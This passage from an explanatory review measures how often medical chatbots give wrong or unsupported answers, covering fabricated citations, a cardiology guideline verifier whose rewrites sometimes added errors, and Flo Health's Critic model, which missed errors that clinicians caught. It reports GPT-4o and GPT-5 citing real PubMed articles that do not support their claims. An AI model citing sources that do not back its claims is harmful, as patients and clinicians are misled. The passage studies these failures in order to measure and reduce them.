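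The format of a reference also matters when models cite from memory. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same 40 medical questions with seven different citation instructions. Five asked for standard reference styles, one for a DOI (a publication's permanent identifier), and one for a PMID (an article's number in PubMed, the US index of medical research). The researchers counted a citation as fabricated if they could not match it to a PubMed article. If it did match, Med-V1, a small model trained for this task, judged whether the article's title and abstract at least partly supported the claim.

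In the three citation styles common in medical journals (NLM, AMA and Vancouver), 61% to 83% of the citations matched an article, compared with 45% to 50% in APA and MLA. Some of that gap may be due to the matching software handling certain styles better than others. Most of the DOIs were invalid. Every PMID matched an article, so all of them would have passed a check that the source exists. PubMed numbers its articles in sequence, so almost any plausible number belongs to some article. But the article did not support the claim in 96.3% of cases for GPT-4o and 85.7% for GPT-5. For example, GPT-5 cited a paper on imaging during keyhole surgery for a claim about skin moisturisers.

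With the five standard formats, 43% to 56% of the matched citations did not support their claims, and GPT-5 did about as well as GPT-4o. These rates are probably too high, because Med-V1 does not read the full articles. When Jin and colleagues ran it on about 57,000 cited statements from published clinical guidelines, it found no support for 45.8% of them. The comparison between formats is more reliable than the rates, since any such bias affects all the formats.

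However, some of the guideline citations were wrong. Two reviewers checked 100 statements that Med-V1 had flagged as contradicting their sources and confirmed the error in 32. More than half of those 32 statements concerned whether a treatment works.

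## A checker that compares each claim with cardiology guidelines

In the Johns Hopkins study, a judging model scored the chatbots' finished answers. A deployer can also run such a check before the user sees the answer, and rewrite any claim that fails. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) built a system that does this, then audited the checker's decisions by hand. The checker found many errors but missed others, and some of the corrections created new errors.

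The study uses questions that a clinician, rather than a patient, might ask. Of the 160 questions, 100 describe a patient and ask how a guideline applies, and 60 ask for a specific fact, such as a threshold for surgery. They cover four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology, published between 2021 and 2025, on heart-valve disease, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), diseases of the heart muscle, and prevention. A practising internist reviewed and approved every question.

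### Write first, check afterwards

GPT-5.4 wrote each draft with no guideline text in its prompt. The prompt required six or seven sentences with specific thresholds and no hedging. The system used retrieval only to check the drafts, so they probably contained more errors than drafts written from retrieved passages would.

A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, then split the draft into single claims. For each claim about a guideline, software retrieved the five most similar passages, and GPT-4.1-mini marked the claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable. Supported and unverifiable claims stayed in the answer. If GPT-4.1-mini refuted a claim, GPT-5.4 received the claim with a one-line reason and rewrote the answer. The system checked the new version in the same way and allowed up to three rewrites.

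The researchers compared four ways of searching the guidelines. The first retrieved large passages, such as a whole table of recommendations. The second split most tables into single recommendations. The third also limited the search to the right guideline, and the fourth narrowed it further to the right section. The researchers knew the right section because they had written the questions from it, but a public chatbot would have to guess the section.

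They ran each of the four versions three times on all 160 questions, which gave 1,920 final answers. For each question in each run, the four versions started from the same draft, so the answers come from 480 drafts.

### Why half of the alarms were false

The verifier refuted 606 claims on the first check. The researchers compared each one with the guidelines, and the internist confirmed those they had provisionally classed as real errors.

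| What the audit found | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline (a real error) | 284 | 46.9% |
| The claim agrees with the guideline (the verifier's mistake) | 235 | 38.8% |
| Another source backs the claim, and the guideline doesn't contradict it | 50 | 8.3% |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6.1% |

The verifier's *precision*, the share of its alarms that are real errors, ranged from 44.7% with large passages to 50.6% when the search covered only the right section. A developer who counted every alarm as an error would therefore report about twice as many errors as the verifier had correctly flagged.

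The verifier accepted 14,274 claims and refuted about 4% of the total. The 322 false alarms amount to only about 2% of the sound claims. Precision was still low because real errors were also rare, so about half of the alarms were false.

Many of the 284 real errors were repeats, because the four versions checked the same drafts and some errors recurred between runs. The researchers counted 59 different errors, in the answers to 39 questions:

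- 25 (42.4%) gave a wrong number, such as a shifted cut-off or dose.
- 14 (23.7%) changed the strength or direction of a recommendation.
- 8 (13.6%) gave the wrong official grade for a recommendation or its evidence.
- 6 (10.2%) applied a correct statement to the wrong group of patients.
- 6 (10.2%) cited a part of the guideline for something it doesn't contain.

Only the last group clearly consists of fabrications in the narrow sense. Some of the wrong numbers may have no source either, but Masimov and colleagues think GPT-5.4 mostly recalled a value from an older guideline, or from a neighbouring threshold or patient group.

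### How many errors the verifier missed

*Recall* is the share of real errors that a verifier flags. In a single run, the verifier flagged between 35.6% and 41.2% of the 59 known errors, depending on the search. Over three runs combined, it flagged 71% to 80% of them, but it caught only about 12% of those in all three runs. Masimov and colleagues therefore recommend running the system three times where recall matters. One version costs under two cents per run, so repeating it would be cheap.

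But each run began with a new draft, so an error GPT-5.4 made in one run might not appear in the next. The second run would then count as a miss even though the verifier had no error to find. The single-run figures may therefore understate how well the verifier checks a given draft. The 71–80% figure for three runs may also overstate the benefit to a user, who receives only one answer and gains little when the system finds an error in another. A deployer would need to check the same draft three times, and the study doesn't report how much that would help.

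Checking the same draft with different searches finds more errors. The best version found 47 of the 59 errors over its three runs, and the other versions found the remaining 12. Their combined recall is 100% because the list includes only errors that at least one version flagged. Errors that every version missed aren't counted, so all these recall figures overstate the share of errors the verifier catches.

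Two other studies had people look for errors independently and measured recall against what they found. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar system, mostly on questions about cancer treatment. GPT-4o wrote drafts from retrieved guideline passages and then checked them. Human assessors judged every claim, including those GPT-4o had accepted. Across four sets of questions, recall ranged from 46% to 78% and precision from 66% to 100%. In development tests, adding four worked examples to each prompt raised recall from 44% to 78% but lowered precision from 95% to 61%.

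In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) found much lower recall on questions closer to those a health chatbot might receive. Clinicians had marked the errors in long answers about mental health and prenatal care. As the verifier, GPT-5.4 used a library of 30 million medical passages and found 25.6% of the errors, with a precision of 56.4%. Recall across six verifiers ranged from 8.1% to 34.9%. Letting GPT-5.4 reason about eight times as long left its recall unchanged, and replacing the library with Google search lowered it to 17.4%.

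The size of the library may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Vladika and colleagues wrote many of their questions from the guidelines that the verifier searched, so the relevant passage usually existed and was fairly easy to find. Huang and colleagues could not count on this. Most of the passages their best search returned matched the claim poorly, often because they concerned a different group of patients or mentioned the subject without confirming or contradicting the claim.

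A deployer can raise recall by treating doubtful claims as failures. When Huang and colleagues also counted "no evidence" and "ambiguous" verdicts as alarms, GPT-5.4's recall rose to 55.8% and its precision fell only to 47.1%, but the share of claims it flagged tripled from about 7% to 22%. The cardiology system instead let unverifiable claims through.

### How a correction creates an error

Suppose the sexual-health clinic's chatbot drafts the correct sentence "You can take ulipristal up to 120 hours after sex." The verifier retrieves a passage that gives 72 hours for levonorgestrel, a different drug, and refutes the claim. The language model changes 120 to 72, as instructed. On the next check, the verifier retrieves the same passage and marks the new sentence as supported, and the process stops. The user receives an answer that has passed every check but contains an error that wasn't in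 the draft.

The same sequence occurred in the cardiology study, where the verifier wrongly refuted 75 different claims that agreed with the guidelines. Rewriting turned 15 of these into errors and weakened another 17. Where the verifier was right, the corrections did more good than harm. Of the 59 real errors, rewriting corrected 38, narrowed 8 into more defensible claims, and turned 4 into other errors.

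Masimov and colleagues then counted the claims in the final answers that the verifier still refuted when the process ended. There were 76, of which 27 were correct and 49 were errors. The system had failed to fix 26 original errors, its corrections had introduced another 17 (35% of the 49), and the remaining 6 had other origins.

Vladika and colleagues compared whole answers before and after checking, and found that checking improved more answers than it made worse in all four of their sets. It improved 20%, 10%, 50% and 7.7% of answers, and made 8%, 0%, 7.5% and 3% worse, respectively. The 50% came from the hardest questions, which were real cases that a hospital's cancer specialists had discussed. The margin was small on the neurology questions, where most answers didn't change.

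### From 1.7% of answers to about one in five

The 49 genuine errors appeared in 32 of the 1,920 final answers, which gives the study's headline rate of 1.7%. The researchers report a reduction "by roughly an order of magnitude", from 284 errors to 32, but this compares 284 claims with 32 answers. Counted in claims, the errors fell from 284 to 49, or by 83%.

The 1.7% also leaves out every error that the verifier accepted. To estimate how common those were, the researchers first had GPT-5.4 judge 300 claims that the verifier had marked as supported. It disputed 11 of them. The internist then reviewed all 11, along with 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong, and so were two of the 89. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 gives:

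(11/300 × 3/11) + (289/300 × 2/89) = 1.0% + 2.2% = 3.2%

The confidence interval is wide (0.7% to 6.7%) because the estimate is based on five errors. If 3.2% of the 14,274 accepted claims are wrong, the verifier missed about 450 errors, more than the 284 it found.

The drafts would have contained about 736 errors (284 found and 452 missed). If the rewriting left the accepted claims unchanged, the final answers would have contained about 501 (49 found and 452 missed), so checking would have removed about a third of all errors. Across the confidence interval, the reduction ranges from 19% to 62%.

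The 3.2% is a claim-level rate, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.7%. The formula used earlier for a run of correct answers also works for the claims within one answer. If p is now the error rate per claim and k the number of claims, the share of answers with at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The verifier accepted an average of 7.4 claims per answer (14,274 ÷ 1,920). If 3.2% of accepted claims are wrong and errors are independent, about 21% of answers (1 − 0.968^7.4) would contain at least one error that the verifier had accepted, roughly twelve times the headline rate. Using the ends of the confidence interval for the 3.2% gives 5% and 40%.

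The share of answers with missed errors is lower if the errors cluster, as they seemed to in SourceCheckup. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) examined 40 responses to questions about a set of documents and found hallucinations in 12. The faulty responses averaged 1.5 hallucinations for ChatGPT, 3 for Google's NotebookLM and 4 for Gemini. If each affected cardiology answer had three missed errors, only about 8% of the answers would contain any. Researchers can avoid the conversion by measuring both rates directly, as *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) does for legal questions.

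It is also unclear whether the 14,274 accepted claims include the unverifiable ones that the system let through. The internist reviewed only claims marked as supported, so if the count includes unverifiable claims, the 3.2% is applied to some claims of a kind that nobody sampled. If it leaves them out, the answers contained more unchecked claims, and the estimate of one in five is probably too low. The internist's sample also came from the first check, so the review would have missed any wrong rewrite that the verifier later accepted.

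The internist found errors in one answer in five, but all five errors were altered thresholds, recommendation grades or patient groups rather than inventions. Two answers defined a fast atrial rhythm as at least 175 beats per minute, where the guideline gives 170. One left 130 out of a blood-pressure target that includes it, and another raised a treatment from "should be considered" to "is recommended". The fifth widened the group of patients who could exercise at low risk. Some of these errors could affect treatment, but a patient might never notice others. By the rule used earlier for the Japanese chatbot, finding no inventions in about 100 claims is still compatible with a rate of up to about 3%.

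### Deleting, replacing or rewriting a claim

In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) compared rewriting a claim that fails a check with deleting it or replacing it with a sentence from the source. They used 916 answers that a detector had flagged in RAGTruth, the general, non-medical collection in which people have marked the unsupported passages. A verifier then marked 3,014 of the 7,926 claims in those answers as unsupported.

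One claim was that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source gave the possible prison term but not the date. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it kept the correct one: "She could face 15 years in prison." Replacing a claim could go badly wrong, as in a restaurant review where the software replaced a claim about the ambiance with a sentence about the menu.

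To keep the rewriting model from adding errors, the researchers rejected any rewrite that introduced a number, date or name missing from the source, and they ran the verifier again on the rest. Of the 1,686 proposed rewrites, 913 passed. When a rewrite failed, the software tried replacing the claim with a sentence from the source, and it deleted the claim if that failed too.

Three language models then judged whether each answer still contained anything unsupported. The table gives the share of answers in which they found something.

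| Judging model | Original | Claims deleted | Claims replaced | Claims rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

All three models ranked the methods in the same order, but their estimates of how many answers were still faulty differed widely. After rewriting, Qwen classified 65.2% of the answers as faulty, while Gemma classified 97.7% of the same answers as faulty. A developer could therefore report a reduction of 28 percentage points or of less than 2, depending on which model was the judge.

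None of these rates is close to the true rate. Human annotators had found no unsupported content in 176 of the original answers, but the three models judged 74.4%, 78.4% and 97.7% of those answers faulty. The correction for grader error used on the AI Overviews can't fix Gemma's figures, because Gemma flagged clean and faulty answers at almost the same rate.

Deletion scored best but kept only 64.3% of the text, while rewriting kept 80.1%. A measure that counts only unsupported content will always favour removing more, and an empty answer would score perfectly. Mulakkayala and colleagues didn't measure whether the repaired answers were still useful, so we can't tell from their results which method is best for readers.

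The harm from deletion depends mainly on what share of claims the verifier flags. In this study it flagged 38%. Its precision was 40.1% on the claims that the researchers could match to human annotations, and the system edited 83.5% of the answers that annotators had found error-free. The cardiology verifier had similar precision but flagged only 4% of claims. Deleting all 606 flagged claims would have removed 322 that were not real errors, about one for every six answers, but it could not have turned a correct claim into a wrong one. For a health chatbot with a verifier like that, deletion may be safer than rewriting, provided that the answer keeps any necessary warnings.

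### What a second verifier adds

Masimov and colleagues also gave the 606 refuted claims to GPT-5.4, with the same passages and instructions. It refuted 383 of them, including 234 of the 284 real errors. If the system had acted only when both models refuted a claim, precision would have risen from 47% to 61%, but the system would have missed 50 more real errors. The second model would also have prevented some damage, because it did not refute 45.5% of the claims in the cases that the researchers classed as harmed by correction.

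A second verifier can also catch errors that the first one missed, but by the weighted estimate GPT-5.4 would have caught only about a third of them, since the claims it disputed account for 1.0 of the 3.2 percentage points. The researchers suggest that two verifiers together could intercept most of the remaining errors, noting that GPT-5.4 had refuted three of the five wrong claims that the internist found. But those five are not a representative sample, because the internist reviewed every claim that GPT-5.4 had disputed and less than a third of the others.

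GPT-5.4's disagreement is still a useful signal. Of the accepted claims it disputed, 27% were wrong, compared with 2% of the others. The disputed claims made up less than 4% of the accepted ones, so a deployer with a few hours of a clinician's time could have the clinician read those first.

GPT-5.4 had also written the drafts, so it may have judged some of its own errors to be correct. Using another company's model would reduce this risk but not remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

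Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this overlap reduces the value of extra judges. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to what a verifier does. Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people and calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

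effective judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the result is 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2. An unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single judge. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases.

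In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested more elaborate checking on 300 general claims, with the evidence supplied. A small model judged 186 of them correctly. Asking it five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict raised that to 196. The researchers also built a procedure in which two roles proposed findings, software checked their quotations and a separate auditor judged each finding. When this procedure reached a verdict, they used it in place of the small model's, which gave 195 correct answers at a similar cost. An auditor from a different model family was no more independent of the original judge than one from the same family.

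Repeating the check doesn't always help, though. Vladika and colleagues combined several verdicts from the same verifier and found no significant gain, and recall fell. The effect depends on how the verdicts are combined. If one run is enough to flag a claim, extra runs can only raise recall, but they also add false alarms. If a majority must agree, the system misses errors that the verifier flags only occasionally. In the cardiology study, more than half of the errors each version caught were flagged in just one of the three runs.

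A simpler program might add more than another language model, because it would fail in different ways. Masimov and colleagues suggest software that compares the numbers and verbs such as "recommended" or "considered" in a claim with those in the retrieved passage. They estimate it would have caught four of the five errors the internist found, but they haven't built or tested it.

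## A sexual well-being chatbot tested on real users

Many of the error rates so far come from questions that researchers wrote, or collected elsewhere and later entered into a chatbot. Flo Health, which makes a period-tracking app, instead released a chatbot to a small share of its users and had clinicians review the answers. *Safety-focused development and evaluation of an LLM sexual well-being chatbot for women* (McGee, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) reports clinically inaccurate answers in 47 of 5,195 live dialogues, or 0.90%. The clinicians judged none of the answers likely to cause major harm. The company had hoped that a second language model could pick out the answers that needed a clinician's attention, but the model missed some errors that clinicians caught.

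### A narrow subject and a fixed refusal

The chatbot, Expert, accompanies an in-app sexual wellness programme in which a certified sex therapist leads users through lessons and exercises. It works from a medically verified knowledge base and follows 28 medical rules, which limit what it may answer, and 16 product rules, which deal with tone and format. One product rule requires every reply to end with a follow-up question.

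If a user asks about a symptom or condition that the programme doesn't mention, Expert should decline with a set reply saying that it "can only discuss topics related to the content we've covered in our sessions" and that a worried user should speak to her healthcare provider. The team gives the example of a question about how doctors diagnose endometriosis, a condition in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. A reply that names keyhole surgery as the standard test counts as a bad answer, even if it is true, because the programme doesn't cover the subject.

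Flo chose sexual well-being because it considered the subject less risky than topics such as pregnancy. It also ruled out diagnosis, emergency advice and decisions about how urgently someone needs care. Users could open the chatbot only after starting the programme, so its answers were meant to reinforce material they had already seen. All these choices probably lowered the error rate, but a clinic that answers questions about emergency contraception couldn't copy most of them.

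### From invented cases to 3% of users

The second model, Critic, received the same rules as Expert but ran on a different language model to make shared mistakes less likely. For each rule, the team wrote three pairs of answers, each with one good and one bad answer, and explained what made them good or bad. Critic learned from two of the pairs and Expert used the third. On synthetic cases, 84.16% of the answers Critic flagged were bad (its precision), and it flagged 95.76% of the bad answers (its recall). Both figures exceeded the team's minimums of 80% and 90%.

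Clinicians then judged Expert's own answers in three further stages.

| Stage | Reviewed | Inaccurate | Limit for inaccurate answers | Potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented cases | 820 answers | 8 (1.0%) | 10% | 9 |
| Doctors' stress test | 360 answers | 6 (1.7%) | 20% | 6 |
| Live release | 5,195 dialogues | 47 (0.9%) | 10% | 13 |

The 820 answers came from 341 invented cases, each with up to three messages from the user. The team focused on common questions and high-risk subjects. When clinicians found a mistake, the team changed the rules and tested again, so it used these cases to develop the chatbot as well as to test it.

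In the stress test, five doctors, four of whom had taken no part in developing Expert, wrote to it themselves. Half of their cases were attempts to make it fail. The doctors found that Expert sometimes overgeneralised about complicated relationships, didn't make its uncertainty clear, or said too little about professional help in borderline situations.

For the live stage, Flo gave the chatbot to about 3% of the programme's eligible users. Reviewers read all the answers daily until they had read 5,000. A staged release limits how many people a serious fault can reach before someone notices it, but it doesn't protect the person who receives the first bad answer, because the review happens afterwards. The 0.90% is therefore the rate of errors that reached users.

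The team set the limits by judgement, since no accepted benchmark existed. The 10% limit is loose, since the live release would have met it with 519 inaccurate dialogues. The limit for major harm was far stricter, at less than 0.02%, or one in 5,000, but none of the stages was large enough to test it. By the formula used earlier for the Japanese chatbot, finding no cases of major harm in 820 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, and finding none in 5,195 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.06%. The team would have needed about 15,000 dialogues with no cases to show that the rate was below its limit.

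Clinicians found nine potentially harmful answers among the invented cases but only eight inaccurate ones. If each answer received a single harm grade, at least one was accurate but still potentially harmful.

### Why Critic did worse on real conversations

After the first 5,000 answers, Flo had planned to read mainly answers that Critic flagged, along with complaints from users and answers governed by rules that often failed. But when the researchers compared Critic's flags with the clinicians' judgements, they found that Critic had not consistently flagged inaccurate or potentially unsafe answers. They concluded that its flags alone were not enough to choose which conversations people should read.

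At the recall measured on synthetic cases, Critic would have missed about two of the 47 inaccurate dialogues. The paper doesn't report how many it actually missed, so the size of the drop in recall is unknown. That figure would have been among the study's most useful, because other deployers are likely to consider the same setup.

McGee and colleagues attribute the failure partly to tuning Critic on synthetic cases. They also warn that two models with the same rules may share blind spots, even when the underlying models differ. This could happen because the team made each bad example to break a particular rule, and such answers are fairly easy to recognise with that rule at hand. The live errors were mostly small factual mistakes, oversimplified explanations and unclear wording, which may break no rule. Suppose a user asks why she has lost interest in sex and the chatbot puts it down to stress,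 without mentioning that some medicines have this effect. The subject is allowed, the tone is kind and the reply ends with a question, but she may need to know about the medicines.

The synthetic precision is also a poor guide to live use, because bad answers are much rarer there. Suppose half of the synthetic answers were bad, as in the pairs that the team wrote. The share of good answers that Critic wrongly flagged would then be:

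recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision = 0.958 × 0.158 ÷ 0.842 = 18%

If Critic had kept the same recall and still flagged 18% of sound dialogues, it would have flagged 45 of the 47 inaccurate live dialogues and about 930 of the sound ones. Fewer than one in twenty flags would have been correct. This could still have been worthwhile, since clinicians would have read about 970 dialogues instead of 5,195, but it depended on Critic keeping the same recall, which it did not.

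Expert's own error rate, by contrast, was about the same on invented cases as with real users. That may be a coincidence, because the team chose risky subjects for the invented cases, which would raise the error rate, and corrected the rules after each failure, which would lower it. Deployers can't assume that test results will match results with real users, since Rosa, the Norwegian cancer chatbot, did much worse with newly diagnosed patients than in its earlier test.

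McGee and colleagues suggest adding more, and more independent, checks on answers. They also propose sorting conversations by the risk of the user's question, in addition to flagging suspect answers. Clinicians could then prioritise conversations about, for example, pain or coercion, even when a model has not flagged the answer. This would catch some of the errors that Critic misses, although software would still have to recognise the risky questions.

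### How far the 0.90% can be trusted

Chance alone leaves a fairly narrow range. A count of rare, independent events has a standard error of about its own square root, so the 95% confidence interval for the 47 dialogues is:

47 ± 1.96 × √47 = 34 to 60 dialogues, or 0.65% to 1.16%

The interval would be wider if a few users had many of the conversations, because errors in one person's conversations may be related. The paper doesn't give the number of users.

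The paper is less clear about whether the rate is a share of answers or of conversations. It describes the live review as covering 5,000 responses from 5,195 dialogues, which is odd, since every dialogue should contain at least one response. Dividing by 5,000 barely changes the rate (0.94%), but the difference between answers and conversations matters more. The invented cases averaged 2.4 answers each. If the 0.94% applies to single answers, and real conversations were about as long, roughly 2.2% of conversations would contain an inaccurate answer.

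The researchers also counted incoherent, incomplete and irrelevant answers as "inaccurate", and they don't report fabrications separately. Anywhere from none to 47 of the dialogues could contain an invented fact, though the researchers' description of the errors suggests that the number was well below 47. But the count leaves out any errors the reviewers missed.

Refusals complicate any comparison with other chatbots. Expert's rules would have made it decline many of the questions that Latt and colleagues collected in Melbourne. Flo's clinicians presumably counted a proper refusal as accurate, whereas the Melbourne physicians seem to have marked refusals as incorrect.

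McGee and colleagues don't report what share of live questions Expert declined, but they say that most were within its scope and that the main subjects were desire, arousal, relationships and contraception. Refusals were therefore probably too rare to change the error rate much. If a fifth of the dialogues had consisted only of refusals, the error rate among the rest would have been 1.1%.

The people who ran the study also had an interest in its result. Seven of the nine authors worked for Flo Health, the other two were consultants, and eight of the nine held shares or other equity in the company. This doesn't make the counts wrong, and the paper describes Critic's failure unusually openly. But deciding whether an answer is "incomplete" takes judgement, and an outside team might have classified some answers differently. The study also had no comparison group, such as users who read the same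 lessons without a chatbot.

### A million dialogues

Even an error rate below 1% produces many errors in a popular app. The table scales the live results up to a million similar dialogues. The square-root shortcut is inaccurate for small counts, so their ranges come from the exact distribution for rare events.

| Clinicians' judgement | Found in 5,195 | Expected per million | Range allowing for chance |
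|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | 47 | 9,000 | 6,500 to 11,600 |
| Potentially minor harm | 11 | 2,100 | 1,100 to 3,800 |
| Potentially significant harm | 2 | 400 | 50 to 1,400 |
| Potentially considerable harm | 0 | 0 | up to 580 |
| Potentially major harm | 0 | 0 | up to 580 |

Most of the inaccurate answers would be harmless, according to the clinicians' grading. Majorly harmful answers matter most to a deployer, but the study provides the least evidence about them. None appeared in 5,195 dialogues, which is good evidence that they are rare, but several hundred could still occur in a million dialogues.

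Flo had planned how to monitor a wider release. Each week, staff would have read a random 5% of dialogues, up to 50, plus any that Critic or users had flagged. A significant change to the model or the prompt would have triggered an additional review. This matters because both models belonged to outside providers, who can change them.

The maximum of 50 would apply once the chatbot had more than 1,000 dialogues a week. At a million dialogues a year, staff would read about one in 385. With an error rate of 0.90%, the random sample would include an inaccurate dialogue roughly every two weeks. If the rate doubled, a month's sample would contain about four errors instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. A fault that occurred once in 5,000 dialogues would appear in the sample about once every two years.

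A plan like this relies mainly on the flagged conversations, and the company had made its plan conditional on Critic working well. Users can report a rude or confusing answer, but they often can't recognise a false one. The wider release didn't happen during the study, so the planned monitoring never began and nobody knows how well it would have worked.

### The HIV companion in South Africa

A WhatsApp chatbot in South Africa has had far more use and deals with riskier subjects. Think Global Health's *How AI Besties in South Africa Are Changing Uptake of HIV Medication* describes Aimee, which the non-profit Audere Africa developed with Shout-It-Now, a health service for young people. Aimee and a newer version, Self-Cav, answer questions about HIV prevention, sex and mental health, mostly from girls and young women. Tata (2026), in *Community Voices at the Centre*, reports that 9,310 young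 people joined Aimee between March and November 2025. Audere's platform as a whole had passed 60,000 users and 680,000 inquiries by April 2026, according to Morris (2026), in *What's AI beyond ChatGPT?*

The software uses retrieval-augmented generation, a dictionary of local slang, and safety triggers that detect potentially harmful content. In July 2025, Morris, Maricich and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Abstracts from IAS 2025, the 13th IAS Conference on HIV Science* that these mechanisms had effectively limited inaccuracies, but that "hallucination rate data are still under analysis". Tata's and Morris's 2026 slides don't include the rate. There is little reason to expect it to match Flo's 0.90%, which would mean about 6,000 inaccurate answers to 680,000 inquiries. Flo's chatbot is limited to one programme, while Bokolo, Govathson and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Care from Anywhere*, describe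 Audere's as designed to answer any health or lifestyle question.

Mail & Guardian's *Meet the AI chatbot that's talking to young South Africans* (2025) reports that Audere pays trained young people to read conversations with the identifying details removed and mark answers right or wrong. They are probably better than most doctors at judging slang and tone, but perhaps less able to spot a wrong detail about a drug. Audere could use their marks to calculate its own error rate. When the software flags a user as high-risk, for example after possible exposure to HIV, a health worker can contact her by phone number without learning who she is.

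Nearly 30% of messages to Aimee arrive outside working hours, when no nurse is available. Tata found that users are more likely to bring up a crisis or seek emotional support at those times. One young woman told Aimee in their third conversation that she was thinking about ending her life, which she hadn't mentioned in the first. A count like Flo's of inaccurate answers wouldn't show whether a chatbot responds well to such a disclosure, or whether a person follows up in time.

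The chatbot also uses what it has learned about a user. In an example from Morris's slides, a user asks whether swallowing semen can make her pregnant. The chatbot correctly says no, warns about sexually transmitted infections, and suggests flavoured condoms because she had said she didn't like condoms. Using earlier conversation makes the advice more useful, but it can also lead a search to the wrong passages, as the test with European heart guidelines showed. Reviewers therefore need to test long conversations as well as single questions.

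Published studies of Audere's tools have mostly measured whether people like them. Bokolo and colleagues had 97 young women try the companion in supervised sessions, and its average usability score was 87.7 out of 100. In *Acceptability, Usability, and Clinical Appropriateness of an AI-Powered Tool*, Mahlalela, Maboa and colleagues tested a related chatbot, Your Path, with 100 adults who had each received a mock HIV test result. It scored 81.6 for usability, but 15 of the 100 said its answers weren't always consistent. The researchers also asked 25 health workers to read two conversations each, and most found the chatbot's summaries clinically appropriate. But they read at most 50 conversations in total, so even if none had contained errors, the true error rate could have been nearly 6%.

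There is similar evidence for another HIV service, the Ukrainian assistant TWIIN. Malakhova and Marouniak (2025) report that it had nearly 39,000 sessions and that 85% of users rated it four or five out of five, but they don't give an error rate.

The closest measured comparison from Africa involves a tool for clinicians. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 responses a language model wrote to primary care clinicians' notes. Reviewers found fabricated or clinically inaccurate information in 50 of them, or 3.4% (confidence interval 2.5% to 4.5%). In 14 cases, the model had misidentified a drug or misread an abbreviation. It took "FGC", which stood for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision. In others, it misjudged a measurement, such as by treating a blood-oxygen level of 95% as abnormal at Nairobi's altitude. Flo's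 definition also counts incomplete and irrelevant answers. On another measure, 50 responses addressed the clinical problem only partly or not at all. By a definition like Flo's, the rate would therefore be between 3.4% and 6.8%, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

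## What reviewers and automated graders miss

Flo's rate of 0.90% counts only the errors its clinicians noticed, and most other rates from human review have the same weakness. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, measured how many errors reviewers overlook. They had people and a language model search the same chatbot answers for errors, then asked a second group of people to rule on the disputed passages. A typical reviewer in the first group had caught only about a fifth of the errors on the final list.

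### Two rounds of review

Cecil and Freedman, at the University of Southern California, collected 541 answers to questions that a patient or parent might ask about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. The general language models Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 wrote the answers. GPT-4.1 wrote 140 of them and was told to slip a factual error into each.

Software split each answer into sections at its line breaks, so a section was often a single paragraph or bullet point. Twenty people did the first review, marking the sections that contained errors: eight medical professionals, six students training for medical professions and six AI researchers. Statements that misjudged certainty, risk or urgency also counted as errors. Most sections had at least two reviewers.

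GPT-5 searched every section that made a factual claim. The researchers had told it in the prompt that errors were fairly rare and that it should be very confident before reporting one. They then selected 834 sections for a ruling.

| Reason for the ruling | Sections |
|---|---|
| First reviewers disagreed with one another | 402 |
| Only GPT-5 flagged an error | 389 |
| The prompt had asked for an error, but nobody found one | 35 |
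| First reviewers flagged an error, but GPT-5 did not | 8 |

At least one general practitioner and at least one fact-checker reviewed each section, and both saw the earlier comments about suspected errors. The doctors answered from their own knowledge, while the fact-checkers had to look for published evidence. The doctors found an error in 692 sections (83%) and the fact-checkers in 596 (71%).

### Why 85% agreement can be little better than chance

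Any two first reviewers gave a section the same verdict 85% of the time, but they scored only 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. Alpha is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. Researchers usually want at least 0.8. The formula is:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

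The published counts cover 13,217 pairs of verdicts. Both reviewers marked an error in 313 pairs, neither did in 10,859, and they split in 2,045, so the observed disagreement was 15.5%. Overall, 10.1% of the verdicts were "error". Two people who gave verdicts at random in that proportion would disagree in this share of cases:

2 × 0.101 × 0.899 = 18.2%

Alpha is therefore 1 − (15.5 ÷ 18.2), or 0.15. The 85% agreement rate is high mainly because both reviewers usually saw nothing wrong. When one reviewer marked an error, another reviewer of the same section also marked one only 23% of the time.

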